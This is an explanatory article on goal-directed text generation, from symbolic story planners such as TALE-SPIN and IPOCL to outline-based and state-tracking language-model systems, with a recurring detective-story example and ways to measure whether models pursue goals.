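# Goal-directed text generation: how language models have been given aims and plans, and whether they pursue them

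## What it would mean for a text generator to pursue a goal

In goal-directed text generation, a computer program writes text to achieve a set goal. The goal may be a feature of the text, such as a story ending with a wedding, or an effect outside it, such as persuading a customer to renew a contract. By the 1970s, some programs could plan stories towards a chosen outcome, but their builders had to supply the knowledge of each story world by hand, and the sentences came from templates. Most text generators today are language models, which learn from large collections of text and write far more fluently. This basic training doesn't give them a plan, so it is an open question whether an aim organises the stories they produce or whether those stories only resemble others that had one.

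### How a language model writes

A language model is a program trained to predict the next token of a text, a token being a word or part of a word. Given "The inspector picked up the", it assigns a probability to every token it knows: perhaps 12% to "phone", 5% to "letter", 3% to "glove" and next to nothing to "Tuesday". To write, the program draws one token at random in these proportions, adds it to the text, and predicts again from the lengthened text. In symbols, the probability of a whole text w1, w2, …, wn is

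P(w1) × P(w2 | w1) × P(w3 | w1, w2) × … × P(wn | w1, …, wn−1)

where the bar means "given".

Such a program can still be working towards something, even though each factor depends only on what came before. The formula is a law of probability and holds for any source of text, including a novelist who chose the murderer before writing a word. Whether the program is pursuing a goal depends on how it arrives at each probability. Its computation at "glove" may take account of a later scene in which the glove fits only one suspect, or it may reflect only that inspectors in such books often pick up gloves.

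Developers usually do more than train a model on basic prediction. They may also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to shift its predictions towards them. For instance, in *Goal-Directed Story Generation*, Alabdulkarim, Li and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned the early language model GPT-2 on science fiction plots so that it would continue a prompt in that manner.

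Instruction-following models are language models that developers have trained further, typically with example answers and human ratings, to carry out requests. A user can give such a model a goal in plain words, whereas a model without this training may treat the request as the start of a document and continue it.

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer. This thinking can contain an explicit plan, but the answer does not necessarily follow it.

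Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it tries. The system's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next word, sentence or conversational move. The reward is a number that stands in for success at the goal, and training adjusts the policy to increase the reward. The value of a situation is the total reward expected from then on, usually with later rewards counting for less. A dull sentence that makes a good ending more likely can therefore have high value even if it earns no reward itself.

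Turning a goal into a reward can lose part of the goal. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe a theorem that in any finite environment of the standard kind, there is some way to divide policies into good and bad that no reward can express if it depends only on the latest state. Similarly, a reward computed from only the last sentence of a detective story can depend on whether the inspector arrested somebody, but not on whether anything earlier in the story pointed to that person.

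A model judge is a language model that scores or compares texts in place of human raters. Researchers use model judges to grade finished texts and to supply rewards during training, so a fault in the judge affects both the grades and the training.

### Two detective stories

Suppose two detective stories open with the same sentence: "The clock in the hall had stopped on Sunday, and nobody had thought to wind it." Both continue in the same dry voice, and in both the inspector takes a long look at the clock. In the first story, the nephew claims he sat in the library on Tuesday night until the hall clock struck ten. The inspector solves the case by realizing that the clock could not have struck, so the nephew is lying. In the second, the inspector also finds a muddy boot and half a letter, and then the gardener confesses to the murder, which he committed over an unpaid debt. The clock has no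 effect on this plot and is there because houses in such stories have stopped clocks.

Sentence by sentence, the gardener story may imitate the form as well as the nephew story does. It is stylistically consistent, meaning that it keeps to the manner and topic of its genre, whether or not anything in it serves an aim. It lacks something close to what critics of detective fiction call fair play. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025) divides fair play into two requirements. The clues must support the solution in hindsight, so that the reader had a real chance of solving the mystery, and the ending must not be trivially easy to predict. Many of the language models in that study wrote stories that were adequately surprising or adequately coherent, but not both.

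We need to ask separately whether the text reaches a set goal, whether the goal organises the text so that earlier parts are there for the sake of later ones, and whether the model itself intends the result.

A text can reach a goal without being organised around it. A program could, for example, add "The inspector arrested the nephew" to the end of any story. Alabdulkarim and colleagues guarded against this by also asking for a logical plot leading up to the goal and a reasonable length, so that the system could not jump straight to a closing sentence.

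A story can be organised around its solution even if the language model that wrote it had no such intention. An editor could draw ten thousand stories from a model and publish the one in which the clock matters. The solution would organise the published story, but the editor would have supplied the aim by choosing it. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, argues that whether a physical system displays goal-directed behaviour depends on what an observer counts as the agent. The editor and the model together make a goal-directed writer, but the model alone may not be one. The same caution applies to any system in which one program holds the goal and a language model supplies the words. Intention in the philosopher Paul Grice's strict sense further requires that the speaker intend to affect a hearer through the hearer's recognition of that intention.

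### Four signs of goal-directedness

Four signs count as evidence that a goal is at work in a text:

- the generator reaches the goal more often than by chance;
- a changed goal changes the text;
- earlier text prepares the goal;
- the text returns to the goal after a diversion.

Good style by itself produces none of them, as the gardener story shows at each point.

"More often than by chance" needs a baseline. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, built one into their measure:

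goal-directedness = (R_model − R_random) / (R_best − R_random)

R_model is the model's average total reward, and R_random is the average for a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random. R_best is an estimate of what the model could earn by making full use of its abilities, which the researchers inferred from its performance on separate parts of the task. A model scores 0 if it does only as well as random choice and 1 if it makes full use of its abilities, even if those are limited. On tasks of measuring and stacking blocks, most of the early-2025 models in the study scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements to learn how tall the blocks were.

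For stories, the fairer baseline is the same model writing the same kind of story with no goal set, since randomly chosen tokens yield gibberish. Detective stories usually end with somebody caught, so an ending with a capture is little evidence that the generator pursued that goal. Alabdulkarim and colleagues had a similar problem when they used types of verb as goals, because every model had a high success rate on the common types. A better goal would be a culprit the experimenter picks at random beforehand, since a generator with nothing but good style would choose that culprit no more often than chance.

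The test of changing the goal comes from animal psychology. A rat learns the way to water in a maze, and the experimenter then moves the water. If the rat stops going to the old place after minimal training, psychologists take this as evidence of a goal, whereas a rat that keeps going there is acting from habit. Abel and Ho treat this flexibility, in which goals combine with new knowledge to change behaviour, as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. To test a text generator in the same way, one can ask for the same story with a different murderer. In the nephew story, the writer has to rework the alibi and may have to remove the clock. In the gardener story, the writer only has to replace "gardener" with "cook". Almost any change to a language model's prompt alters the output, and a mention of poison will bring more poison into the text, so only changes that help to bring about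 the new ending count as evidence of a goal.

A means differs from an ornament because it prepares for a goal. Abel and Ho give the example of a person with the goal of running the Boston marathon, who draws up a training plan and does not skip practice. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how preparation and habit can mix in one system. In its experiment, a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, moved step by step through a grid towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key first and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The key resembles the clock in the gardener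 story. The model pursued its goal competently but was still biased towards an object that usually belongs with such goals, so a few well-placed preparations in a text do not show that the rest of it serves the goal.

The remaining sign that a system is pursuing a goal is that it recovers when diverted. Samengo notes that goal-directed agents can reach a goal from many starting points and usually get round obstacles, as footballers bring a ball into the net from anywhere on the pitch. Everitt and colleagues tested for something similar. In one task, they gave each of the model's actions a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one and added an irrelevant Wikipedia passage to a fifth of the status messages. In another, a tower of blocks fell partway through, and the model could rebuild it or give up.

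The simplest version for a story would be to insert a paragraph about the inspector's holiday and see whether the text returns to the murder, but this is weak evidence. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), a study of simulated creatures, relays a point from Heylighen (2023), who defines goal-directedness by a system's tendency to settle back after disturbance but excludes a ball returning to the bottom of a bowl, since nobody would intuitively call that pursuing a goal. A language model may return to the murder in the same way, because the surrounding pages are about it. A better diversion would undo a step towards the ending, such as a sentence in which the cook admits to having wound the clock on Monday after all, so that the nephew's alibi holds again. If the text is still heading for the nephew's guilt, it will need to include some other way of breaking the alibi.

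The four signs are open to two doubts that Arghal and colleagues raise about behavioural tests in general. A system that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability, and a system with some other goal may behave as required when that happens to be useful. They therefore also examined the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each prediction. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more sceptical. It argues that neither behaviour nor internal evidence can yield an objective measure, and that a score indicates only how well a formal model fits the system under study. This is a serious difficulty for inferring intentions from test results, but less of one for claims about texts. Any two readers can check whether the murderer can be swapped without changing another sentence, and agree on the answer. This remains true if the writer is an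 imitator of detective stories good enough to pass every test. If its clues always fit, it has written organised stories, and any remaining dispute is about the imitator.

### What has changed since 2021

In 2021, Alabdulkarim and colleagues could still write, "Language models are, however, not goal-directed." They meant that one could not simply give a model an opening and a goal and expect it to reach that goal after some arbitrary number of further passages. They called neural story generators "backwards-looking" because such programs produce whatever is likely given a window of earlier tokens, and the resulting stories tended to meander or repeat themselves. This was a fair description of GPT-2. Their remedy was to use reward to steer stories towards a chosen event.

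That statement is out of date for language models in general. Models now pursue goals through long tasks with checkable results, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for the evaluation group METR that public models are quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research. It remains an open question whether models also pursue a goal when that goal is to affect a reader.

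One measure of progress is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as how long a task would take a human expert if a model is expected to succeed at it at a given rate, usually half the time. It measures task difficulty, not how long the model runs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the time horizon doubled every four months on METR's original plot, and some abilities were still improving exponentially in the November 2026 update. The original tasks are mostly in software, and a program can score them. METR also found that performance drops substantially when the scoring is holistic.

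No program can check in the same way whether a reader suspected the nephew too early, or felt cheated by the gardener. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where programs can check solutions, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined. The latest METR results suggest that this difference matters. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model judge does something similar when it stands in for a reader, so the same weakness may make it harder both to train text generators towards such goals and to measure whether they succeed.

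## Planning utterances and plots with symbolic planners

Before language models, researchers used symbolic planners to build text generators around explicit goals, so that anyone could check why each step was there. A symbolic planner is a program that takes a description of a world, a list of possible actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. The goal can be a change in somebody's beliefs if the builder has specified how each utterance affects beliefs.

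A symbolic planner represents the world as a collection of facts. A fluent is a fact that can change, such as whether a door is open. An action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are its changes to fluents. The planner assumes that everything else stays the same. Many planners work backwards from the goal. They find an action with the right effect and treat any unmet preconditions of that action as new goals. The plan is finished when every remaining precondition already holds.

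### Speech acts as planned actions

Cohen and Perrault (1979), in *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*, applied this method to conversation. A speech act is something people do by speaking, such as requesting or warning. Cohen and Perrault defined speech acts as actions whose effects are mostly on what the speaker and hearer believe about each other. In plain words, four of their definitions are:

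| Action | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| REQUEST an act | The hearer can do the act | The hearer believes that the speaker wants the act done |
| CAUSE-TO-WANT an act | The hearer believes that the speaker wants the act done, and that he or she can do it | The hearer wants to do the act |
| INFORM of a statement | The statement is true, as far as the planner believes | The hearer believes that the speaker believes the statement |
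| CONVINCE of a statement | The hearer believes that the speaker believes the statement | The hearer believes the statement |

Requests, statements and physical actions also have the precondition that the agent wants to perform them. REQUEST and CAUSE-TO-WANT are separate because a speaker cannot directly control a hearer, who may understand a request and still refuse it.

Suppose that a program, S, is in a room with John and has the goal that John be outside. The planner works back from this goal:

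1. John's walking out would achieve the goal. He can do this only if he is in the room, which he is, and if he wants to walk out, which S has no reason to believe. That John wants to walk out therefore becomes a new goal.
2. CAUSE-TO-WANT would achieve the new goal. John knows that he can leave, so the only missing precondition is that he believes S wants him to.
3. REQUEST has exactly this effect. John is able to leave, and S wants to make the request because it is now part of S's own plan. Nothing is missing, so the plan is complete.

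The conversation then runs in the opposite order. S asks John to leave, John realises that S wants him to, he comes to want it himself, and he goes.

INFORM provides another way to complete the plan. S could tell John, "I want you to leave." The statement is true, since John's leaving is one of S's goals, and it gives John the same belief as the request would. Cohen and Perrault point out that the two utterances are not interchangeable. A speaker who said "I want you to leave" can later claim to have only stated a wish, which is much harder after a request. Their definitions do not capture this difference.

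If S believed that John already wanted to leave, the planner would stop at the first step and S would say nothing. One of the philosopher John Searle's earlier conditions on requests was that the hearer isn't obviously going to do the thing anyway. Here, that condition follows from planning in general, because the planner adds an utterance only to bring about something that isn't already true. The utterance therefore depends on the goal much more strictly than one can show for a language model by changing its prompt and seeing the text change.

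Cohen and Perrault treated a question as a request to inform, which exposed a fault in their definitions. If a speaker S wants to know where Mary is, S can't plan for Joe to state a particular location, because S would already have to know the answer. They had to add a version of INFORM for which S needs to believe only that Joe knows the location. Requests made through a go-between, such as "Ask Tom to tell me where the key is", caused another problem. The first definition of REQUEST required S to know beforehand what the go-between believed about Tom, so they rewrote the preconditions to remove this requirement.

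The weakest part of the theory is its model of the hearer. John wants to leave as soon as he learns that S wants it, and any hearer accepts whatever the speaker seems to believe. Cohen and Perrault acknowledged that real persuasion takes more than this. They also noted that the theory bizarrely lets a speaker lie, see that the hearer is convinced, and then come to believe the lie because the hearer does. They postponed the requirement that the hearer recognise the speaker's intention, which Grice considered essential to communication. The theory also doesn't cover wording. A planner of this kind can plan a request that John leave, but something else has to turn it into an English sentence.

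### TALE-SPIN

James Meehan's TALE-SPIN, a program written at Yale in the 1970s, used planning to make up stories about animals. Each character had needs, such as hunger, and a set of methods for meeting them. In *EP 5.2*, Wardrip-Fruin (2008) follows one story from Meehan's dissertation, in which the user answers questions about the characters as the story unfolds.

Arthur Bear is hungry. To eat honey he must get some, and to get some he must find out where it is, so he asks his friend George Bird. George lies to him about a bee named Ivan who owns some honey. Arthur goes to find Ivan, discovers that nobody is there and trusts George less. He then offers George a worm in exchange for Ivan's real location, but George eats the worm and makes fun of him. The next method on Arthur's list is a threat, which the program rules out because the user has said that Arthur feels a little dominated by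 George. Eventually Arthur runs out of methods and stays hungry.

Arthur keeps finding new ways towards his goal after each setback, which is one of the signs of goal-directedness. But the goal is only Arthur's, and nothing in the program was working towards a story about a bear humiliated by a bird. Wardrip-Fruin notes that Arthur was bound to fail once the user chose hunger as his problem, because neither character knew of any food for bears. Dehn (1981), in *Story Generation After TALE-SPIN*, made a similar criticism, describing the program's perspective as that of "an impartial world simulator". Dehn was developing an alternative, AUTHOR, which was meant to pursue a writer's narrative goals. TALE-SPIN had a mode that could produce particular fables by fixing the facts of the world in advance, but the aim then came from whoever chose those facts.

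The program's most famous stories are errors. In one, Henry Ant falls into a river next to his good friend Bill Bird and drowns, because characters could not yet notice anything unless somebody told them. Meehan then gave them that ability. In another version, Bill rescues Henry but gravity drowns, because the program represented gravity as a character that moved both Henry and itself into the river, and gravity had no way out. In a third, Joe Bear offers Irving Bird a worm for telling him where some honey is, then another worm for telling him where to find a worm, and so on forever. Meehan fixed this by having the program keep a record of failed goals. Each repair dealt with common sense that he had overlooked or written down badly.

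### The author's goal and the characters' goals

A planner that starts from the ending has the opposite problem to TALE-SPIN. *Narrative Planning* (Riedl and Young, 2014; first published 2010) gives the example of a story that must end with a princess locked in a tower and a king dead. An ordinary planner may return a plot in which the princess kills the king and then locks herself in the tower. This plot achieves the goal but doesn't explain why she would do either.

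Riedl and Young therefore separated the author's goal, the story's outcome, from the characters' goals. The characters need not want that outcome, as the king presumably doesn't want to die. Riedl and Young's planner, IPOCL, relies on two kinds of structure.

A causal link connects two actions when the first makes a precondition of the second true. For example, killing the dragon makes it possible to take a lamp from its body. Another action threatens the link if it could occur between the two and undo that precondition.

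A commitment frame consists of a character, a goal, and the actions the character takes to pursue it. The final action must achieve the goal. Something earlier in the story, or in the starting situation, must also give the character a reason to adopt the goal. Events that nobody has to intend, such as accidents, need no frame. Riedl and Young call these events happenings.

The planner accepts a plot only if every precondition holds when needed, no action threatens a causal link, and every action other than a happening belongs to a commitment frame. Otherwise it goes back and tries something else.

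Riedl and Young tested the planner on a story loosely based on *Aladdin*. Jafar is a king and Aladdin is his loyal knight. A dragon in the mountains has a magic lamp with a genie inside. The story must end with Jafar married to Jasmine and the genie dead. The planner built the plot roughly as follows:

1. It added a wedding to produce the marriage. The bride and groom must love each other, and both need a reason to marry, so the planner opened a commitment frame for each.
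2. It gave Jafar his reason with a happening, in which he sees Jasmine and falls in love.
3. It gave Jasmine hers by having the genie cast a love spell on her. Casting a spell is deliberate, so the genie now needed a reason too.
4. It had Jafar command the genie to cast the spell, for which Jafar must have the lamp and summon the genie from it.
5. It had Aladdin give Jafar the lamp, on Jafar's orders. Aladdin has to get the lamp first, which added a journey to the mountains, the killing of the dragon, the taking of the lamp and the journey home.
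6. It had Aladdin kill the genie. Since a dead genie can't cast a spell, this threatened a causal link, and the killing had to come after the spell.
7. It added a happening in which the genie appears threatening to Aladdin, to give him a reason for the killing.
8. It assigned the remaining deliberate actions to frames. Jafar's order to Aladdin and his command to the genie, for example, both became part of his effort to marry Jasmine.

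A conventional planner, given the same world and outcome, also reached the ending, but in its version Aladdin fetches the lamp without being asked and kills the genie for no stated reason. Jafar falls in love with Jasmine only after the genie has enchanted her.

The genie's threatening appearance shows how the author's goals and the characters' goals fit together. The author wants the genie dead but no character does at the start, so the planner has to find a character who could kill the genie and then an event that would make him want to. This is preparation in the strictest sense, since the event is in the plot only because of the ending. Likewise, the finished text mentions that Jasmine is very beautiful because beauty is a precondition for Jafar's falling in love with her. Such a plan could not include the stopped clock in the gardener story, because no later action depends on it.

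Any plot that IPOCL returns is guaranteed to reach the required outcome and to give a motive for every deliberate action. These guarantees depend on the world its builders wrote down, in which a knight wants whatever his king orders and a monster's scariness is reason enough to kill it. They also rule out many good stories, because characters must achieve every goal they act on. A hero, for example, can defeat a villain only after the villain has got what he wanted.

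The planner took about 12.3 hours to produce the *Aladdin* plot, most of it clearing memory, and examined 673,079 partial plans. It used a hand-written scoring rule that heavily penalised any character goal not on an approved list. Jafar's only approved goal was to marry Jasmine. Without the rule, the computer ran out of memory. The people who built the story world therefore supplied much of the judgement about sensible motives, as well as the ending.

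A separate program turned the plan into English by filling in templates. The prose is clear but does not read like a novelist's, with passages such as "The genie appears threatening to Aladdin. Aladdin wants the genie to die."

Riedl and Young also tested whether their method helped readers. They gave 32 students one of the two *Aladdin* stories and asked them to rate possible answers to questions such as why Aladdin killed the dragon. A psychological model of reading had already sorted the answers into good and poor ones. On a scale from 1 to 4, readers of the IPOCL story gave the good answers an average of 3.20 and the poor ones 1.19, compared with 2.99 and 1.30 for the conventional story. Only the difference for poor answers was statistically significant. The IPOCL story was longer and stated several motives outright, including that Jafar wanted to marry Jasmine. Riedl and Young expected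 the same result without these statements, since readers are good at inferring intentions, but they did not test this, so the experiment is weak evidence that the structure of the plot made the difference.

### Language models on the same problems

Wang and Kreminski (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate Good Stories?*, gave problems of this kind to language models. Each prompt described the characters, the starting situation, the required ending and the permitted actions in ordinary English. Where motives or conflict mattered, it also included their definitions. The model had to reply with a list of actions, and a logic solver checked whether each action was possible, whether the ending followed and whether the plot met the definitions. The evaluation therefore did not depend on a model judge or human taste.

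They used three stories from earlier research. In *Secret Agent*, a spy has to collect a gun and a key, get past guards and kill a mastermind. The spy is the only character to plan for, and his goal is the same as the author's. *Aladdin* is a version of Riedl and Young's problem, and its shortest solution has twelve steps. *Western* adds conflict. A parent steals medicine for a child with a snakebite, while the sheriff tries to kill the parent and the shop owner tries to get the medicine back.

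Ware and colleagues (2013) extended Riedl and Young's approach to allow for failure, so plans can include actions that a character intends but doesn't carry out. In their definition, a conflict exists when an action in one commitment frame would undo a precondition of an action in another, and at least one of the two actions does not happen. The sheriff's plan to kill the parent conflicts with the parent's plan to heal the child, because the parent has to be alive to heal the child.

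The table gives the number of correct plots in 30 attempts. For *Secret Agent*, Wang and Kreminski also tried step-by-step feedback, in which the model proposed one action at a time and the solver returned the new state of the world or the reason the action was impossible.

| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | o1-mini | o1 | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Secret Agent*, alone | 0 | 13 | 26 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
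| *Secret Agent*, with feedback | 0 | 29 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| *Aladdin* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 15 |
| *Western* | 0 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 20 | 6 |

The newest of these models, Claude 3.7, came out in February 2025, nearly two years ago, so the scores don't show the limits of current models. Only o1 and Claude 3.7 solved *Aladdin* at all, and both are reasoning models, so later models with much more reasoning training would probably do better.

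Fourteen correct plots out of 30 is far above chance, because *Aladdin* has 415 possible actions and a random sequence of twelve would almost never work. By this standard, o1 was planning towards the ending. It had more trouble giving the characters reasons to act. Most of its failed *Aladdin* plots were causally sound, meaning that every action was possible and the ending followed, but some actions had no established motive. In one, Aladdin kills the dragon because it threatens him, but then takes the lamp for no reason given in the plot. The failed plots often relied on motives from outside the story, which the prompt explicitly ruled out.

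Problem size does not fully explain these failures. The model did much better on enlarged *Secret Agent* maps than on *Aladdin* problems of similar scale, and it rarely invented a path that wasn't on the map. Wang and Kreminski suggest that the difference comes from the training data, because stories usually show what characters do without fully specifying why. If so, the failures matter more for planning than for storytelling. A reader who sees a knight bring a magic lamp to his king will probably assume that the king wanted it. Riedl and Young found that their readers tended to accept an explanation as long as nothing in the story contradicted it. The solver does not fill in missing motives, so it may reject a plot that readers can easily follow. But the model had been explicitly instructed to establish each motive and did not do so reliably.

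Larger *Secret Agent* maps produced different errors. Plans began to skip steps, although the order usually remained sensible, with the gun and key coming before the guards. Even with feedback, GPT-4o sometimes chose the right goals but switched between them too soon, sending the spy towards the gun, then the key, then back towards the gun without reaching either.

Some *Western* plots met the definition of conflict but contained little dramatic conflict. In an enlarged version of the story, several adventurers with snakebites compete for too little medicine at a general store. Wang and Kreminski did not require unexecuted actions to be possible, so models could have adventurers merely think about taking the medicine, without going to the store. In other plots, one adventurer used up the supply through repeated snakebites, with no rival involved. In the original story, o1 once had the parent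 take medicine from the child to heal the child, which conflicted with the child's plan to use the same medicine. These plots are evidence of goal-directedness, since the models found ways to satisfy the researchers' condition, although the condition was not a good enough substitute for dramatic conflict.

Symbolic planners were still better for this job. Wang and Kreminski cite a planner, Glaive, that solves the original *Aladdin* in 0.06 seconds and the original *Western* in about 28. An attempt by o1 took around 100 seconds on *Aladdin* and 70 on *Western*, and could be wrong. But the comparison leaves out the most laborious part of symbolic planning, which is describing the world in full. The researchers had already done this for both the solver and the models, though a language model can write a story without it.

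Some systems divide the work between a symbolic planner and a language model. In TattleTale, a 2022 system that Wang and Kreminski mention, the planner produces the plot and the language model writes the story from it, which removes the need for templates. Kelly and colleagues (2023) instead used a language model to write the formal description of the story world and a planner to work out what happens in it.

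## Writing an outline first, then the text

The most common way to give a language model a plan is to have it turn the user's request into an outline in ordinary words, then write the text with that outline in its prompt. Unlike symbolic planning, this method doesn't require a formal description of the story world, but it doesn't guarantee that the outline makes sense or that the text will follow it.

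In symbols, the method splits the probability of a text and its plan into two factors:

P(text, plan | prompt) = P(plan | prompt) × P(text | plan, prompt)

Writing an outline first helps because it settles the plot before the model writes sentences that depend on it. Without an outline, a model writing a detective story would have to mention a stopped clock in the opening sentence before any text had established who was guilty. If an outline already says that the guilty nephew will lie about hearing the clock strike, it can make the model more likely to mention the stopped clock in the opening. An outline is also short, so a system can generate several and keep the best one, and a person can correct it in minutes.

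Errors can enter through either factor, because the outline may be bad or the text may depart from a good one. Long stories add another source of error. Most systems write them a chapter at a time, so the second factor becomes a product over chapters c1, c2, and so on:

P(text | plan, prompt) = P(c1 | plan, prompt) × P(c2 | c1, plan, prompt) × …

To save space, these systems often replace earlier chapters with a summary or other record. If neither the outline nor the record contains a detail, a later chapter can easily contradict it.

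### From premises to detailed outlines

Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018) built an early neural version of this method. They collected about 300,000 stories that people had written in response to prompts on Reddit, and trained a system to generate a short premise and then write a story from it. Their 2019 system split the work into three steps, writing first a sequence of actions, then a story with placeholders for the characters, and finally the characters' names.

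*Plan-and-Write* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2019) planned very short stories with a storyline, an ordered list of key words. In one version, the system fixed the whole storyline before writing the first sentence. In another, it alternated between choosing a key word and writing a sentence. Explicit storylines made the stories more coherent and kept them closer to the topic. Only the first version settles the ending before the story begins, which can help the system write an opening that prepares for it.

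By 2022, large models could write outlines without special training. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Re3*, used GPT-3 to write stories of 2,000 to 2,500 words, while limiting the model to 1,024 tokens at a time. Their system, Re3, worked in four stages:

1. It expanded a premise into a setting, up to three characters and an outline with three points.
2. It wrote four passages for each outline point. Before each passage it assembled a new prompt from the relevant character descriptions, the earlier outline points, a summary of recent events, the current outline point and the last passage in full.
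3. It generated several versions of each passage and kept the one that best fitted the story so far and the current outline point, according to two small trained models.
4. It looked for contradictions in facts about the characters and tried to correct them.

Human judges compared the Re3 stories with stories that the same model wrote by simply continuing from the premise. They found a coherent plot in 60.0% of the Re3 stories and 45.7% of the others. They judged 64.0% of the Re3 stories faithful to the premise, compared with 44.0% of the others.

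Three outline points leave the model a lot to invent, and some Re3 stories omitted parts of even this short outline. *DOC* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2022) therefore expanded each point into smaller events, and those into smaller events again. In one outline, a woman named Jenna has decided never to marry but falls for a man named Brian. In the third point, Brian's ex-girlfriend returns and Jenna realises that marriage isn't for her. The system expanded this point into four events, in which Jenna overhears Brian talking to his ex-girlfriend, confronts him, breaks up with him and decides that she is better off alone.

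DOC also used a small additional model, called a controller, to shift the choice of each token towards the current event. The shift started at zero for each event and grew until the passage matched the outline well enough. A stronger shift kept the text closer to the outline but made it repetitive.

Judges compared passages from 20 DOC stories, averaging about 3,500 words, with Re3 passages written from the same top-level outlines. They found 67.6% of the DOC passages coherent, compared with 45.1% of the Re3 passages. They also found 65.3% faithful to the outline, compared with 37.1%, and 60.1% interesting, compared with 39.4%.

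### Outlining backwards from the ending

A language model that writes an outline from beginning to end may wander in the outline just as it would in a story. For this reason, *Automated Story Generation as Question-Answering* (2021) argues that planning at a higher level moves the problem of coherence to that level and still cannot reliably reach a given ending.

In *Neural Story Planning*, Ye, Cui and colleagues (2022) avoided this by working backwards from the ending, as many symbolic planners do. Their program prompted a language model, GPT-J, for what had to be true before each event could happen, and then for an earlier event that could have made it true, without a hand-written list of actions and preconditions. The prompts covered objects a character needs, the condition of those objects, locations, how something became possible, earlier dealings between characters, and reasons.

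One of their plots ends with "Sally shot John". Working backwards, the program added events roughly as follows:

- Sally must have a gun, so she buys one at a store. She must be at the store to do this, so she walks there.
- The gun must be loaded, so she loads it.
- Something must have happened between her and John, so they have an argument at her house.
- John must be at her house for the argument, so he drives there.

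The program then put the events in order. Each event is in the plot because a later event needs it. But the preconditions are GPT-J's guesses, and unlike Riedl and Young's planner, the program does not check whether one event undoes what another requires. The results could be odd. The program required a location for every action, and in one plot John drives to a traffic jam so that he can then drive safely through it.

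Ye and colleagues evaluated the plots by having GPT-3 name the earlier event that made each event possible. It could do this for 85.71% of the events in the planned plots and 71.43% in plots that GPT-J wrote unaided. They acknowledge that the test favours their method, which deliberately adds enabling events. Human-written stories scored 85.39%, but human writers often leave out steps that readers can infer. The planned plots were only about four events long, and Ye and colleagues left turning them into finished prose for later work.

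Recent systems can instead draft the whole plot and then check its structure. *Planning Beyond Text* (Gu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) represents a plot as a graph of events joined by links for causation, foreshadowing or suspense. Language models look for weaknesses, such as missing motives, and propose changes. An ordinary program then rejects any change that creates a causal loop or leaves an event without a path to the ending. The second rule would exclude the stopped clock in the gardener story if the clock had no link to anything later. But a language model supplies the links, so it could label the clock as foreshadowing the confession and satisfy the rule. The program checks only the shape of the graph, not whether the clock helps to solve the murder.

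### A system for writing whole novels

The outlines in these systems contain the main events but few of the details that accumulate in a novel. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, address this with a system called NSTAgent, which writes stories of up to 100,000 words. It adds a record, called the narrative state, that the language model updates after every chapter. The record has three parts:

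- a current description of each character, including location, goals, knowledge and possessions;
- past events that the outline doesn't mention but that may matter later;
- future requirements, such as a planted clue, an unanswered question or a promised confrontation.

In a detective story, a future requirement might be to explain why the stopped clock matters. The system works as follows:

1. The model writes a premise of about 300 words and then an outline with a title, description and target length for each chapter. For stories longer than 10,000 words, it writes a synopsis and a division into acts in between. A 100,000-word story has about 40 chapters. The outline then stays fixed.
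2. For each chapter, the model receives the user's request, the whole outline and the narrative state. It receives no earlier prose, but it can search for a passage or reread a chapter.
3. The model writes the chapter. A program rejects it if its length is more than 20% off target, and the model tries again.
4. The model can correct a contradiction in the new chapter or an earlier one.
5. It updates the narrative state by replacing character descriptions, adding events and requirements, and removing requirements that the chapter has fulfilled.

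Wan and Chen compared this with a simpler system that used the same outlines but rewrote a summary of the story after each chapter. A model judge checked roughly the last 10,000 words against everything before them and counted the contradictions. The table gives the average number of contradictions per 10,000 words for two language models.

| Model and record | 10,000 words | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
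|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | 9.17 | 10.92 | 11.46 | 11.82 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, narrative state | 6.39 | 8.35 | 8.91 | 7.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | 6.65 | 8.97 | 9.10 | 9.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, narrative state | 6.83 | 7.70 | 7.69 | 7.22 |

With GPT-5.6 Luna, the narrative state made no clear difference at 10,000 words but reduced errors in longer stories. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 100,000-word story cost $1.32 using the narrative state and $1.39 using summaries.

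One pair of stories shows how a summary can go wrong. A hero carries a stone that sings when it meets other chosen heroes, as it does in two early chapters. After several rewrites, the summary described the stone as humming and pulsing and stated that it had never sung for the hero. The next chapter then described the stone as singing for the first time since an event before the two early chapters. NSTAgent had recorded each time the stone sang as a separate event, and later updates did not change those records.

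The narrative state can also preserve mistakes. In a horror story, the model named a character Bishop Armitage in the first chapter and Bishop Haldane in the fifth. It recorded the new name in the narrative state, and the bishop was Haldane for the rest of the story. No separate program compares new entries with earlier chapters, and the models rarely used their ability to correct the text.

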